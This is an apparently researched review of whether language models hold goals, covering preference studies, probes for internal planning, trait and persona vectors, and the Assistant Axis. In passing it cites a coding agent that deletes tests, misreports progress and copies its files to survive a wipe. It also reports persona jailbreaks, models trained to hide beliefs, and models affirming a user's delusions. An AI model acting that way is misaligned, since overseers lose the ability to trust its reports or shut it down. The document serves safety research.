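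*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether models rank outcomes the same way in different settings. It gave five models similar choices, either on their own or as part of a writing task: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order stayed similar, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings, but about 61% of the outcomes changed rank between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions. It did so for none of them when the choices were presented on their own.

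Of the five models, Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, was the least. Five models are too few to show a trend, but this is not what one would expect if values simply became more fixed as models improved. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted to read. That difference may not matter much for predicting behaviour in a given setting, but it matters a great deal when looking for a goal.

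Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models will work for what they prefer. They first reproduced the orderly rankings in seven models, with fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts and other pieces for competitions in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Some of these outcomes ranked high for that model and others ranked low. Judges compared the entries without seeing which outcomes were at stake, and the entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

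When told how important it was to do well, the models wrote the preferred entry 76.8% of the time, so they were able to write better. Consequences also had some effect, since entries written for plainly harmful causes won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no sponsor. If the models had doubted that the sponsors existed, harmful causes should have made no difference, unless they triggered the kind of trained reluctance that produces refusals. Zhou and Ackerman tested only writing quality, and they cite other work in which preferences did predict a model's donation advice and pattern of refusals. Apparently, the preference ranking is real and influences some choices, but the model doesn't try to satisfy it whenever it can.

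### The argument from long tasks

Most of this evidence comes from short questions and answers, but the people most worried about goals are thinking of training that rewards models for finishing long tasks, which developers increasingly use. An agent that works for hours meets obstacles that no fixed habit covers, so training should favour whatever keeps it working toward the result as the steps change. Some intermediate aims, such as gathering information or securing resources, help with nearly every long task, so training would keep strengthening them until the model pursued them even where they served no task.

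Hägele and colleagues doubt that this comes easily. Variance builds up over a long sequence of actions unless something corrects it, and systems that act as optimizers of a fixed objective are a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems. RobertM replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and that developers are deliberately training for success over long horizons. The reply is right about rarity. Training doesn't pick systems at random, so the rarity of optimizers among all possible systems is weak evidence of how often training will produce them.

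Marks and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning can create agency from scratch, since networks with no human examples to imitate have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. They expect language models to differ because these models already contain a flexible stock of simulated agents, and adapting one should be easier than building a new kind. But they think this argument weakens as the later stages of training grow. Their impression is that the persona selection model did not become a worse guide during 2025, when developers substantially expanded that training. One year of impressions is weak evidence about models trained far longer on tasks unlike anything a human character would do.

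### What should change a researcher's mind

Several experiments would give different results depending on whether a goal is there to find.

| Experiment | Result that favours looking for a goal | Result that favours mapping dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Block the model's usual route to an outcome | It reaches the same outcome by a route it has never used | It repeats the blocked step or gives up |
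| Weaken one internal direction | Behaviours with no surface resemblance weaken together | One behaviour weakens and the rest continue |
| Keep the stakes and change the setting | The model makes the same trade-offs | The trade-offs change with the setting |
| Make a preferred outcome depend on unrelated work | The work improves | The work stays the same |
| Run one risky situation many times | The actions vary but lead to the same end | The actions vary and so do the ends |
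| Forecast a new situation from the proposed goal | The forecast beats one based on the most similar known contexts | It does no better |

For current language models, the results on trade-offs and incentives mostly favour dispositions, while the preference vector partly supports goals. It is also safer to start with a map of dispositions, because its rows stay useful if researchers later find a goal, and they would first suspect a goal by noticing a group of rows that all serve one end. The coding agent that deletes tests, misreports its progress and copies its files gives some grounds for that suspicion. If someone blocks the copying and the agent finds another way to survive the wipe, adding another row to the map is no longer enough, because the agent's next route will probably not be in the map either.

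## Testing a network for internal search and a stored objective

When somebody blocks the coding agent's way to a second server and the agent finds another, it may have compared several routes and taken the most promising one. It may also just have more habits than anyone had listed. Behaviour rarely settles which, so researchers look inside the network for the search itself. In its simplest form, a search picks the action

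a* = argmaxₐ U(T(s, a)),

where s is the current situation, T(s, a) is the predicted result of taking action a, and U is a score for that result. A network that works this way has to represent candidate actions, predict what each would lead to, score the predictions and act on the best score. If U is a separate part, researchers should also be able to replace it with a different score and see the network pursue the new target with its old skill.

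Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a procedure for detecting planning in a game-playing agent. With a last step added for the stored objective, it goes roughly like this:

1. Pick a task on which planning pays, and for which someone can work out the right plan without consulting the network.
2. Write down which actions, consequences and scores a planner would have to represent.
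3. Train a probe for each, and train the same kind of probe on the raw input. If the second probe does equally well, the information may come from the input and the probe's own work.
4. Watch the readings while the network computes. Plans should grow, and bad ones should disappear.
5. Change the representation and check that the behaviour changes to match.
6. Change the target, leave everything else alone, and check that the network pursues the new target competently.

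### What a search might look like from inside

It is hard to specify in advance what a planner must represent, because a search need not work by comparing complete solutions. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) describes search as a process that shrinks a large space of possibilities to one solution. Picking one out of 2^N possibilities takes N bits of work. Suppose a traveller has about a million possible itineraries (2^20) and notices that only one in 1,024 includes a flight to the right continent. By ruling out the rest, the traveller does 10 of the 20 bits of work before considering any individual itinerary.

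A network could search over constraints, such as the threats that a chess move has to answer, or over compressed descriptions, such as ones that treat a group of pieces as a single unit. Chess masters remember real positions well because they store pieces in such groups, an advantage that disappears on randomly arranged boards. A probe for candidate moves might miss either kind of search.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post that grew out of a research training programme in winter 2022, goes further and suggests that a network is more likely to contain a messy stack of heuristics with some features of search than a separate search module. It compares the network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster has no time to search and relies on heuristics built up over years of careful analysis, so the move resembles the result of a search. Transformers, the design behind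 most current language models, are similarly constrained because information passes through a fixed number of layers, and no layer can run again on its own output within one pass. A routine that the network needs ten times in one pass therefore has to be repeated in ten places.

It also makes testable predictions. A network trained on the knapsack problem, which asks what to pack under a weight limit, should not learn the textbook algorithms. A general language model should use different circuits for chess and Go, although one search algorithm could play both. A commenter expected that a network with enough layers would learn the textbook knapsack method, and the writer replied that this result would change their mind "quite a bit".

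Testing for search is hard partly because search can be defined too broadly. Attention scans many inputs and gives some of them more weight, so if search only meant selection, every transformer could count as searching. The term would then not distinguish one transformer from another. This is a good reason to also require that the network predict the consequences of the options it selects among.

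### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a convenient place to start because players who don't look ahead miss many winning moves, and the correct continuation of a puzzle is known. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine that normally combines a network with a hand-written tree search. They removed the tree search and kept only the network that proposes moves, a transformer with 109 million parameters that computes a separate activation for each of the 64 squares. Any remaining look-ahead had to happen within a single pass through the network.

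The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since pattern matching was probably enough to solve them, and those that Leela itself got wrong. On the remaining 22,500, they used *activation patching*, which copies an activation from a run on a slightly altered board into a run on the original one. If the output changes a lot, the replaced activation held information that the network was using.

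In the middle layers, one of the most important squares was the one where the player's following move would land, two half-moves after the move Leela had to choose. Patching that square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the destination of the immediate move, patching the most influential other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. One attention head often carried information from the future square back to the destination of the immediate move. Setting just one of that head's attention values to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the best move two half-moves ahead with 92% accuracy.

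So Leela looks ahead, at least in hard tactical positions. But all the puzzles had one clearly best line, and the experiments followed only that line. A network that examines one promising line, and plays something safe if that line looks bad, would produce the same results without comparing alternatives.

Later work on the same network shows that look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela would have played if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 hard puzzles, a middle layer had the correct move but the final output did not. Under the same selection rules, the network solved 23,601 puzzles. The look-ahead worked normally in the "forgotten" puzzles, but 87% of them involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the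 network against its tendency to play safe, it recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. A researcher who assumed that the look-ahead controlled the output would have mispredicted Leela's move in all of the forgotten puzzles.

### A Sokoban agent, step by step

The most complete case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. Unlike a transformer, the agent keeps a memory from one step to the next. Before every move it runs its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

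They guessed that a planner would need to represent, for every square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it (up, down, left, right or never) and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. At each layer the agent stores 32 numbers per square. A probe that saw only those 32 numbers had 160 weights, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. It still did far better than probes trained on the raw board. When its predictions were drawn as arrows on the grid, they mostly formed routes from boxes to targets.

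To watch the routes form, they then held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows matched its later moves more and more closely. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and sometimes the agent replaced a short route that didn't work with a longer one that did.

To test whether the arrows mattered, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. So that the short route would seem closed, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's activations for the squares along it, and they added the matching direction vector at the start of the long route. Adding these vectors at the last layer made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of 200 levels, against 27.8% for random vectors of similar size. When the choice was about where to push a box, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

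How the agent builds these routes was still unclear. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed a similar network with 1.28 million parameters. They didn't need probes, because the network stores its plan in individual *channels*. A channel is one of the 32 numbers in a layer, taken across the whole board. In a "right" channel for boxes, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 carry parts of plans. Clearing the memory of those 59 between steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Clearing only 37 of the plan channels, chosen at random to match the size of the other group, still cut it by 41.3%.

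In one level, a box's target lies below it and to the right, and two routes to it are equally good. At first, filters that respond to the picture of the board activate the "down" and "right" channels around the box and, working backward, around the target. On later ticks, other filters copy each activation one square further along its direction. These filters encode the fact that pushing a box right moves it one square right, so they form part of a transition model, the T in the formula. Weaker filters pass activation from one direction to another, which lets a route turn a corner.

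Walls contribute negative values that stop a route from growing through them. If a route runs into a dead end, the negative value spreads back along it and erases it, which is a form of backtracking. The "down" and "right" channels suppress each other on the box's own square. They start out nearly equal, but "down" has slightly stronger connections, so its lead grows until "right" switches off, and the agent pushes the box down. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues deleted the connections between the two channels, and both routes stayed active.

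They used what they had learned to strengthen the route-extending filters by a factor of 1.4, which enabled the network to solve a 40 × 40 level even though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. Four other networks, trained separately, contained the same mechanisms.

The network has candidate routes, predicted consequences and a selection rule, but its score for each route doesn't copy the training reward. In training, the agent earned 1 point for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 0.1 for every step. If the network had copied that reward, long routes should have had weaker activations than short ones, but they don't. The network usually selects a short route only because it connects the box to the target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The selection rule is closer to picking the route that connects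 first than picking the shortest one, though in ordinary levels these are nearly always the same route.

Taufeeque and colleagues say their network shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. In their slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they also call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, but say it has only "sort of a value function". That qualification matters because the original definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective. The network clearly searches, but the objective of getting boxes onto targets exists mainly as filters that start routes at target squares, so much of it is part of the search mechanism.

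### Changing the target

If a capable AI kept its objective in one replaceable place, alignment might become much simpler. John Wentworth proposed a way to use such a structure, "Just Retarget the Search", in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Researchers would find the AI's internal concept for something they want, such as what the user intends, and make it the target of the AI's search process. The plan assumes that trained systems form concepts people can recognise and contain a general search that accepts different targets. Wentworth admits that somebody would still have to choose the right target, and he would not trust the method with a superintelligence.

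A commenter objected that no network can compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten or a million, so the outcome depends mostly on which plans it generates. In the hospital planner described earlier, a new classifier would still receive its plans from the same language model. Another commenter pointed to the chess engine Stockfish, whose heuristics and endgame tables are all designed for winning. Stockfish would have to discard most of those heuristics and tables if its goal were to finish with as many pawns as possible.

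Wentworth replied that a general search can produce its own shortcuts. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which helps with finding a route to any destination. He added that a search that splits a task into subtasks calls itself with a new target each time, so researchers should change only the outermost target. Both sides may be right about different systems, since a separate target is of little use to a network trained on one task but more useful to an assistant that receives a new task every few minutes.

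A small network has passed a modest version of the test. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent trained to find cheese in mazes and identified 11 channels that seemed to track where the cheese was. They edited these channels as if the cheese were on another square and measured how probable the path to that square became, on a normalised scale from 0 to 1. In 13 × 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 over all legal squares when they edited a single channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

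The edit redirects the network only by changing where the cheese appears to be. It doesn't make the network avoid cheese or look for the longest corridor. The result also doesn't require a search, since a network could head for a represented location by habit.

Another approach tries to find the objective without knowing in advance what it looks like. One researcher trained a small agent on one reward, then on another, and treated the change in the weights as a candidate for the stored objective. The researcher reasoned that the agent already understood its environment and mostly had to learn what to aim for. The method failed, apparently because further training changes the agent's habits and its picture of the environment along with any objective. A variation that reversed the change had no visible effect on the agent's inclinations. Training copies on many unrelated rewards and averaging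 the changes might cancel out some of the noise, but that was only a suggestion.

### Planning inside language models

A language model has to plan at least a little to write well. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the word "an" is correct only because "accountant" follows it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning more strictly than earlier work did. Under its definition, a model plans a word if it has an internal representation of that word that causes it both to write the word later (forward planning) and to write a suitable lead-in, such as "an" (backward planning). Being able to decode a future word from the activations isn't enough, because this is also easy for a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which does no planning.

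The tests covered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest two always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the sentences that needed it. In that model, features for "accountant" fed into features that favoured "an", and switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also had such features, but often too few of them were active. Multiplying the features' activations by five corrected many of the mistakes.

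Rhymes require planning over a longer distance. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku had found a representation of "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote a line ending in "starving rabbit" and shaped the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of planning in Qwen3, using 985 opening lines of couplets. In the larger models, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme of the second in about 40% of cases. The words in between changed as well, but they didn't prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original words had. Most of the time, these models retain the required sound and select a rhyming word when the line is nearly over.

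Hanna and Ameisen found no general planning mechanism behind the separate abilities. A model may learn to plan for "an" because it comes up constantly in training, yet never learn to plan a couplet. They suggest that ordinary pre-training puts little pressure on a model to plan, because after each wrong word the model is given the right one and continues from it. Reinforcement learning, where a model has to continue from its own earlier output, may put more. Qwen3-14B is small by current standards, so its short planning horizon is weak evidence about the models people worry about.

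Other recent work on language models has found similarly mixed results. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a "myopic planning horizon" in written reasoning, with activations that mainly support the next few steps. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) notes that the effects of editing a future rhyme vary with the model and the position of the edit. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) names the two levels of evidence: a "planning-compatible representation", which a probe can find, and a "causally active planning site", where patching changes what the model writes.

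Language-model agents raise the same issue in tasks closer to Sokoban. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on text grids of up to 15 × 15. They trained probes to rebuild the map from the model's activations, taken before it had written any reasoning. The rebuilt map was imprecise, but on average it placed the goal less than two squares from its true position. It also helped explain the model's mistakes, because about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, averaged across grid sizes, would have been right on the rebuilt map.

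Plans were much harder to recover. Another probe recovered the next move 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it, but it got the first five moves right in at most 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because routes often run straight, so a probe could score well above it by repeating the same move.

The causal evidence is weaker still. Replacing activations at one layer, at the previously tested positions, didn't change what the agent did. Replacing them at all layers at once did, but only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. A change that large is close to giving the model a different grid, so the result is weak evidence about where the goal is stored or how the model uses it.

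GPT-OSS-20B also strayed from its goal when a grid contained a key that opened nothing. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model has learned that keys matter in games. This looks more like a disposition triggered by seeing a key than a search for the shortest path.

The scores, U(T(s, a)) in the notation above, may be easier to find than the plans. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models on 5 × 5 grids where the agent could see only the neighbouring squares and had to remember the rest. A move's score was the negative of the remaining distance to the goal on the map known so far. A linear probe ranked the best move first in almost every state, but in 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, the probe was right and the model chose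 a worse move. The model chose the best move when the probe was wrong in under 2% of states.

One explanation is that the models compute the best move but don't play it, as Leela does in its forgotten puzzles. But *Before the Choice* (2026) warns that a probe may find good alternatives because the model computed them, because the model represents only the layout from which they follow, or because the probe learned to reconstruct them. Luo and colleagues' probe stayed accurate where a wall forced a detour and simple distance gave the wrong answer. That counts against the probe relying on simple distance alone, but a probe trained on thousands of states could still be reconstructing some of the alternatives itself.

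Their interventions support a connection between scores and choices, but not along the direction the probe used, which had little consistent effect when added to the activations. They then compared pairs of runs that differed only in whether one square was blocked, measured how the activations shifted as the scores changed, and added that shift instead. This changed the models' choices more reliably, mostly in the later layers. Applying it throughout a game raised the smaller Qwen model's success rate from 14% to 30%, though part of that gain came from the probe, which chose the move to favour at each step.

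### Planning, goal locations and objectives

Results like these concern at least three different properties, though people often report them all as evidence that an AI has a goal. A network *plans* if it predicts the consequences of possible actions and the predictions affect what it does. It has a *represented goal location* if something inside it tracks the location of whatever it is heading for. It has a *general objective* if a single stored criterion guides its choices across many kinds of situation, including kinds unlike those in its training.

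| System | Planning | Represented goal location | General objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela (chess) | Causal look-ahead along one line | Future squares, not a final goal | Not tested |
| Sokoban agents | Causal, with competing routes | Yes, and routes start there | No, the score is specific to boxes and targets |
| Maze agent | Not needed to explain the result | Yes, and editing it redirects the agent | Not shown |
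| GPT-OSS-20B on visible grids | A few moves readable, not shown to be causal | Readable, but edits at one layer failed | Not shown, and a useless key distracts it |
| Qwen3 (text) | Causal over a word or two, rarely more | The planned word or sound | Not shown |

None of the three implies the others. The maze agent can represent a location without planning, and a chess network can look ahead without representing the aim of winning anywhere, if it has learned which future positions to prefer. The last column matters most for safety but is nearly empty. To fill it in, researchers would have to find a criterion in one kind of task, change it, and see the change carry over to tasks that share only the supposed objective with the first.

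### What a negative result rules out

If researchers run the whole procedure on the coding agent and find no search, the agent may still be searching. A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe cannot read this variable at this layer. When Arghal and colleagues used a linear probe to reconstruct the map on 11 × 11 grids, its accuracy was 39.1%, and a slightly more complex probe reached 75.7%. If they had stopped at the linear probe, they might have concluded that the model had barely any map. NicholasKees and janus point out that experimenters who try to test whether a network proposes candidates usually test whether it proposes them in a format the probe can read.

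Failed interventions provide equally narrow evidence. The edit may have been at the wrong layer, or a second mechanism may have compensated for it, as the undiscovered cheese-tracking circuits in the maze agent probably would. Planning also seems to develop one task at a time in language models, so finding no planning when a model writes couplets is weak evidence about whether it plans when writing code.

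A negative result is stronger evidence if the same method has already found a search in a similar network. If another agent with the same architecture learned Sokoban, but the probes found no routes and extra thinking time didn't help it, we could reasonably conclude that it doesn't plan the way the first one does. A transformer's fixed number of layers also rules out a long step-by-step search within a single pass, but not a search carried out in the model's written reasoning, where each new word allows another pass.

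Poor performance doesn't rule out internal search either. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela looked ahead to the answer but failed because a preference for safe moves overrode the look-ahead. Fine-tuning, or just an unusual position, could change that preference and let the same look-ahead decide the move.

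## Extracting and checking trait and persona directions

Sandmann and colleagues could push Leela towards bolder moves because they had found something in its activations that corresponded to playing safe. Safety researchers would like similar control over a language model's tendency to flatter people or make up facts. Extracting a trait direction is fairly easy, but it is harder to show that the direction represents the trait, and that it still does when the model plays a different character.

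### From paired prompts to a direction

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* made a routine of the extraction in 2025. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that the routine needs nothing more than a description of the trait in ordinary words. *Neural Transparency* (2025) gives an example for empathy in a small Llama model, which goes like this:

1. Write a pair of system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The positive prompt told the model to respond with deep understanding and genuine care. The negative one told it to be detached, keep to the facts and treat feelings as irrelevant.
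2. Write situations in which empathy, or the lack of it, would show, and collect replies under both prompts.
3. Rate every reply for empathy. Keep replies above 50 from the positive prompt and below 50 from the negative prompt, because models don't always do what a prompt asks.
4. Average the activations over the replies in each set.
5. Subtract the second average from the first.

As a formula,

v = (1/n₊) Σ h(x⁺) − (1/n₋) Σ h(x⁻),

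where h(x) is the average activation at one layer over the tokens of reply x, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of replies in the two sets. This gives a different v at each layer. To choose a layer, researchers often steer with several of them and see where the trait changes most. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, found that the best layer was most often layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in GPT-OSS-20B, so a choice that works for one model may not suit another.

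Suppose each activation had only two numbers. Three flattering replies give (5, 6), (6, 5) and (7, 7), which average to (6, 6). Three plain replies give (2, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 3), which average to (3, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). An activation's score is its dot product with v. The flattering average scores 6 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 8.4 and the plain average scores 3.4, so the halfway point is 5.9. A new activation of (5, 4) scores 6.2, slightly on the flattering side. An activation of (7, 1) scores 5.0, on the plain side, although its first number equals the highest among the flattering replies.

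According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the projection at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, predicts how strongly the reply will express the trait. Anthropic tested this kind of monitoring with system prompts that encouraged a trait to varying degrees, and measured how much each prompt activated the matching vector.

Some traits come in degrees, so a direction can be fitted to scores instead of taken from the difference between two sets of replies. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B to write 406 fictional characters with scores on the Big Five, the five broad traits that personality psychologists commonly measure. It then had the model answer questions as each character and fitted directions to the scores by linear regression. The directions detected personality well, but steering with them was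 less reliable.

### Checks on a direction

Subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets of replies, including any difference in length. Researchers usually test whether the direction affects the trait by steering the model on new prompts. In the example, adding 2v to (7, 1) gives (8.2, 2.6) and raises the reading from 5 to 7. Adding v always raises the reading, so the evidence has to come from what the model then writes.

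A change in the writing is also weak evidence for a direction if any vector of the same length would have caused it, so a good test includes random vectors of that length. It should also measure text quality, since steering often makes a model less coherent. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering only a few attention heads gave the desired control with much less loss of coherence.

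Steering at only one strength can be misleading. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each worked for one task but whose sum steered the model towards a third, unrelated task. These results show that a label on a direction applies, at best, to some range of strengths. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the results don't show how often a difference of averages does.

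Removing a direction tests whether the model relies on it. Replacing h with h − (h·v)v changes (5, 4) in the example to (1.28, −0.96) and the reading to 0. If flattery disappears, the direction probably helped produce it. But plain replies average 3.4, so a reading of 0 is unusual and may disrupt the model for reasons that have little to do with flattery. Setting the reading to 3.4 would be a fairer test. If flattery continues, the model may not use the direction, or it may have another way to produce flattery.

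A direction should also do better than easier methods. The easiest is to ask the model, but this is a poor way to learn about traits. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points to questionnaire items with the same meaning that produced different scores for neuroticism. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering while four open models either answered questionnaires about risk or performed risky tasks. They compared nine ways of extracting vectors and found that largely separate directions control what a model reports about its risk-taking and what it does. A researcher who validated a direction for risk-taking with a questionnaire could easily pick one that controls the model's reports instead of its behavior. We also can't assume that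 models observe their own activations. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reproduced a year of experiments on this across many models and concluded that other factors explain much of the apparent self-knowledge.

A classifier that reads the model's text is a much stronger competitor. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared four lie detectors: two activation probes, a classifier based on the probabilities a model gives to words, and a language model that judged the written reasoning. Across 31 open models prompted to lie, all four worked better on more capable models. The researchers then tested the detectors on 13 models they had trained to hide beliefs. The probes and the probability classifier did much worse, while the judge of the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. The judge had an advantage because the researchers had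 used the written reasoning to verify what the models believed. The judge would have less to work with if a model wrote down less of its reasoning, but these results give no reason to expect the probes to do better in that case.

### The Assistant Axis

The same arithmetic works for whole characters. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the "assistant vector" mentioned earlier, began with 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Lu and colleagues wrote five system prompts for each role and asked the same 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. One question, for example, asked how the character views people who take credit for others' work. A language model judged whether each reply fully took on the role, partly took it on while still identifying as an AI, or didn't take it on. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged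 the activations over the full role-play replies to get one vector and over the partial ones to get another. They did this for three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

In all three models, the role vectors varied most along a direction running from characters like the bard and the trickster to ones like the reviewer and the consultant. The roles were arranged along it in nearly the same way in each model (correlations above 0.92). The models' ordinary replies, with no role to play, lay almost at the consultant end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle of the next nine directions of variation.

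Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant Axis* as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of all the fully played roles. They recommend this definition over using the main direction of variation among roles, because in another model that direction might be something else. All the directions of variation among roles together accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats, so the axis alone leaves out most of it. Much of the rest probably reflects what the replies are about.

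The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. When Lu and colleagues used it to steer models that had only learned to predict text, completions of "My job is to" shifted towards therapists and consultants and away from religious callings. This fits the persona selection model, which holds that later training selects a character the network could already simulate.

Steering confirmed that the axis affects behaviour. Without steering, models given a role such as economist usually still described themselves as AI systems. When asked where it came from, unsteered Qwen named its developer, but with some steering away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, theatrical prose when Lu and colleagues steered them much further. Moderate and strong steering therefore had different effects, as in Hewitt's result, though nobody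 designed this direction to produce that difference.

The researchers also tried 1,100 *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. These told the model to play a character likely to help with harmful requests. The jailbreaks worked 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, while the same requests without a character worked at most 4.5% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant made harmful replies much rarer. In most cases, the model still discussed the question but gave a harmless answer.

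Models also moved along the axis when nobody was trying to make them. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each kind of topic. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing, but moved steadily away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI. They also moved away when users pressed them to reflect on their own nature, disclosed emotional distress, or asked for writing in a particular voice. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation brought them back.

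The latest user message largely determined the model's position. A numerical summary of the message's meaning explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The term "drift" may therefore overstate the momentum, since a user who becomes more distressed with every message would produce the same gradual change. A small text classifier reading only the user's messages could presumably predict much of the movement but couldn't correct it.

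Distance from the Assistant made harmful replies more likely, but not certain. A model's position in one turn had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with its rate of harmful replies in the next, and harmful replies were very rare near the Assistant end of the axis. A model playing an angel was about as far from the Assistant as one playing a demon, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

To hold a model in place, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*, which steers only when the reading falls below a floor τ:

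h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

If v is (1, 0), τ is 3 and h is (2, 5), the reading is 2, which is 1 below the floor, so the formula adds 1 along v and gives (3, 5). If h is (4, 5), the reading is above the floor, so the minimum is 0 and h does not change. The cap had to cover several layers at once, 8 of Qwen's 64 and 16 of Llama's 80, in the later part of each network.

The best settings reduced harmful replies to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same or rose slightly. Lu and colleagues chose those settings by comparing many on the same kinds of tests, so the results probably overstate the method's performance a little. They also set the floor near the Assistant's average reading, so the cap presumably alters many ordinary replies too. Four benchmarks can't show whether those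 replies get worse, particularly in creative writing, where users often want the model to leave its default voice. The jailbreaks had worked at least 65.3% of the time without the cap, so more than a quarter still work with it.

The replayed conversations show more clearly what the cap could be useful for. In one, Qwen told a user with growing delusions about AI consciousness that they were not losing touch with reality, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. With the cap, it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. These are single conversations with simulated users, and none of the three models was a frontier model or was trained to reason at length.

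### An audit of 53 traits

Zeng and colleagues used trait directions to survey two models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Their 53 traits covered how a clinician talks to patients, how a teacher treats young children, how an agent handles tasks, and general style and personality. For each trait, they generated replies first without steering and then with the trait's vector added at increasing strengths, and a language model scored the replies from 0 to 100.

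They called a trait *natural* if its unsteered score was at least 70 and the strongest steering raised it by no more than 10 points. These are the behaviours a model expresses by default. A trait was *steerable* if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10, so the model could show it but usually didn't. It was *intractable* if it started low and steering barely moved it, or if the model refused to write the examples needed to extract a vector. Adding up their results for the four areas gives these totals:

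| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
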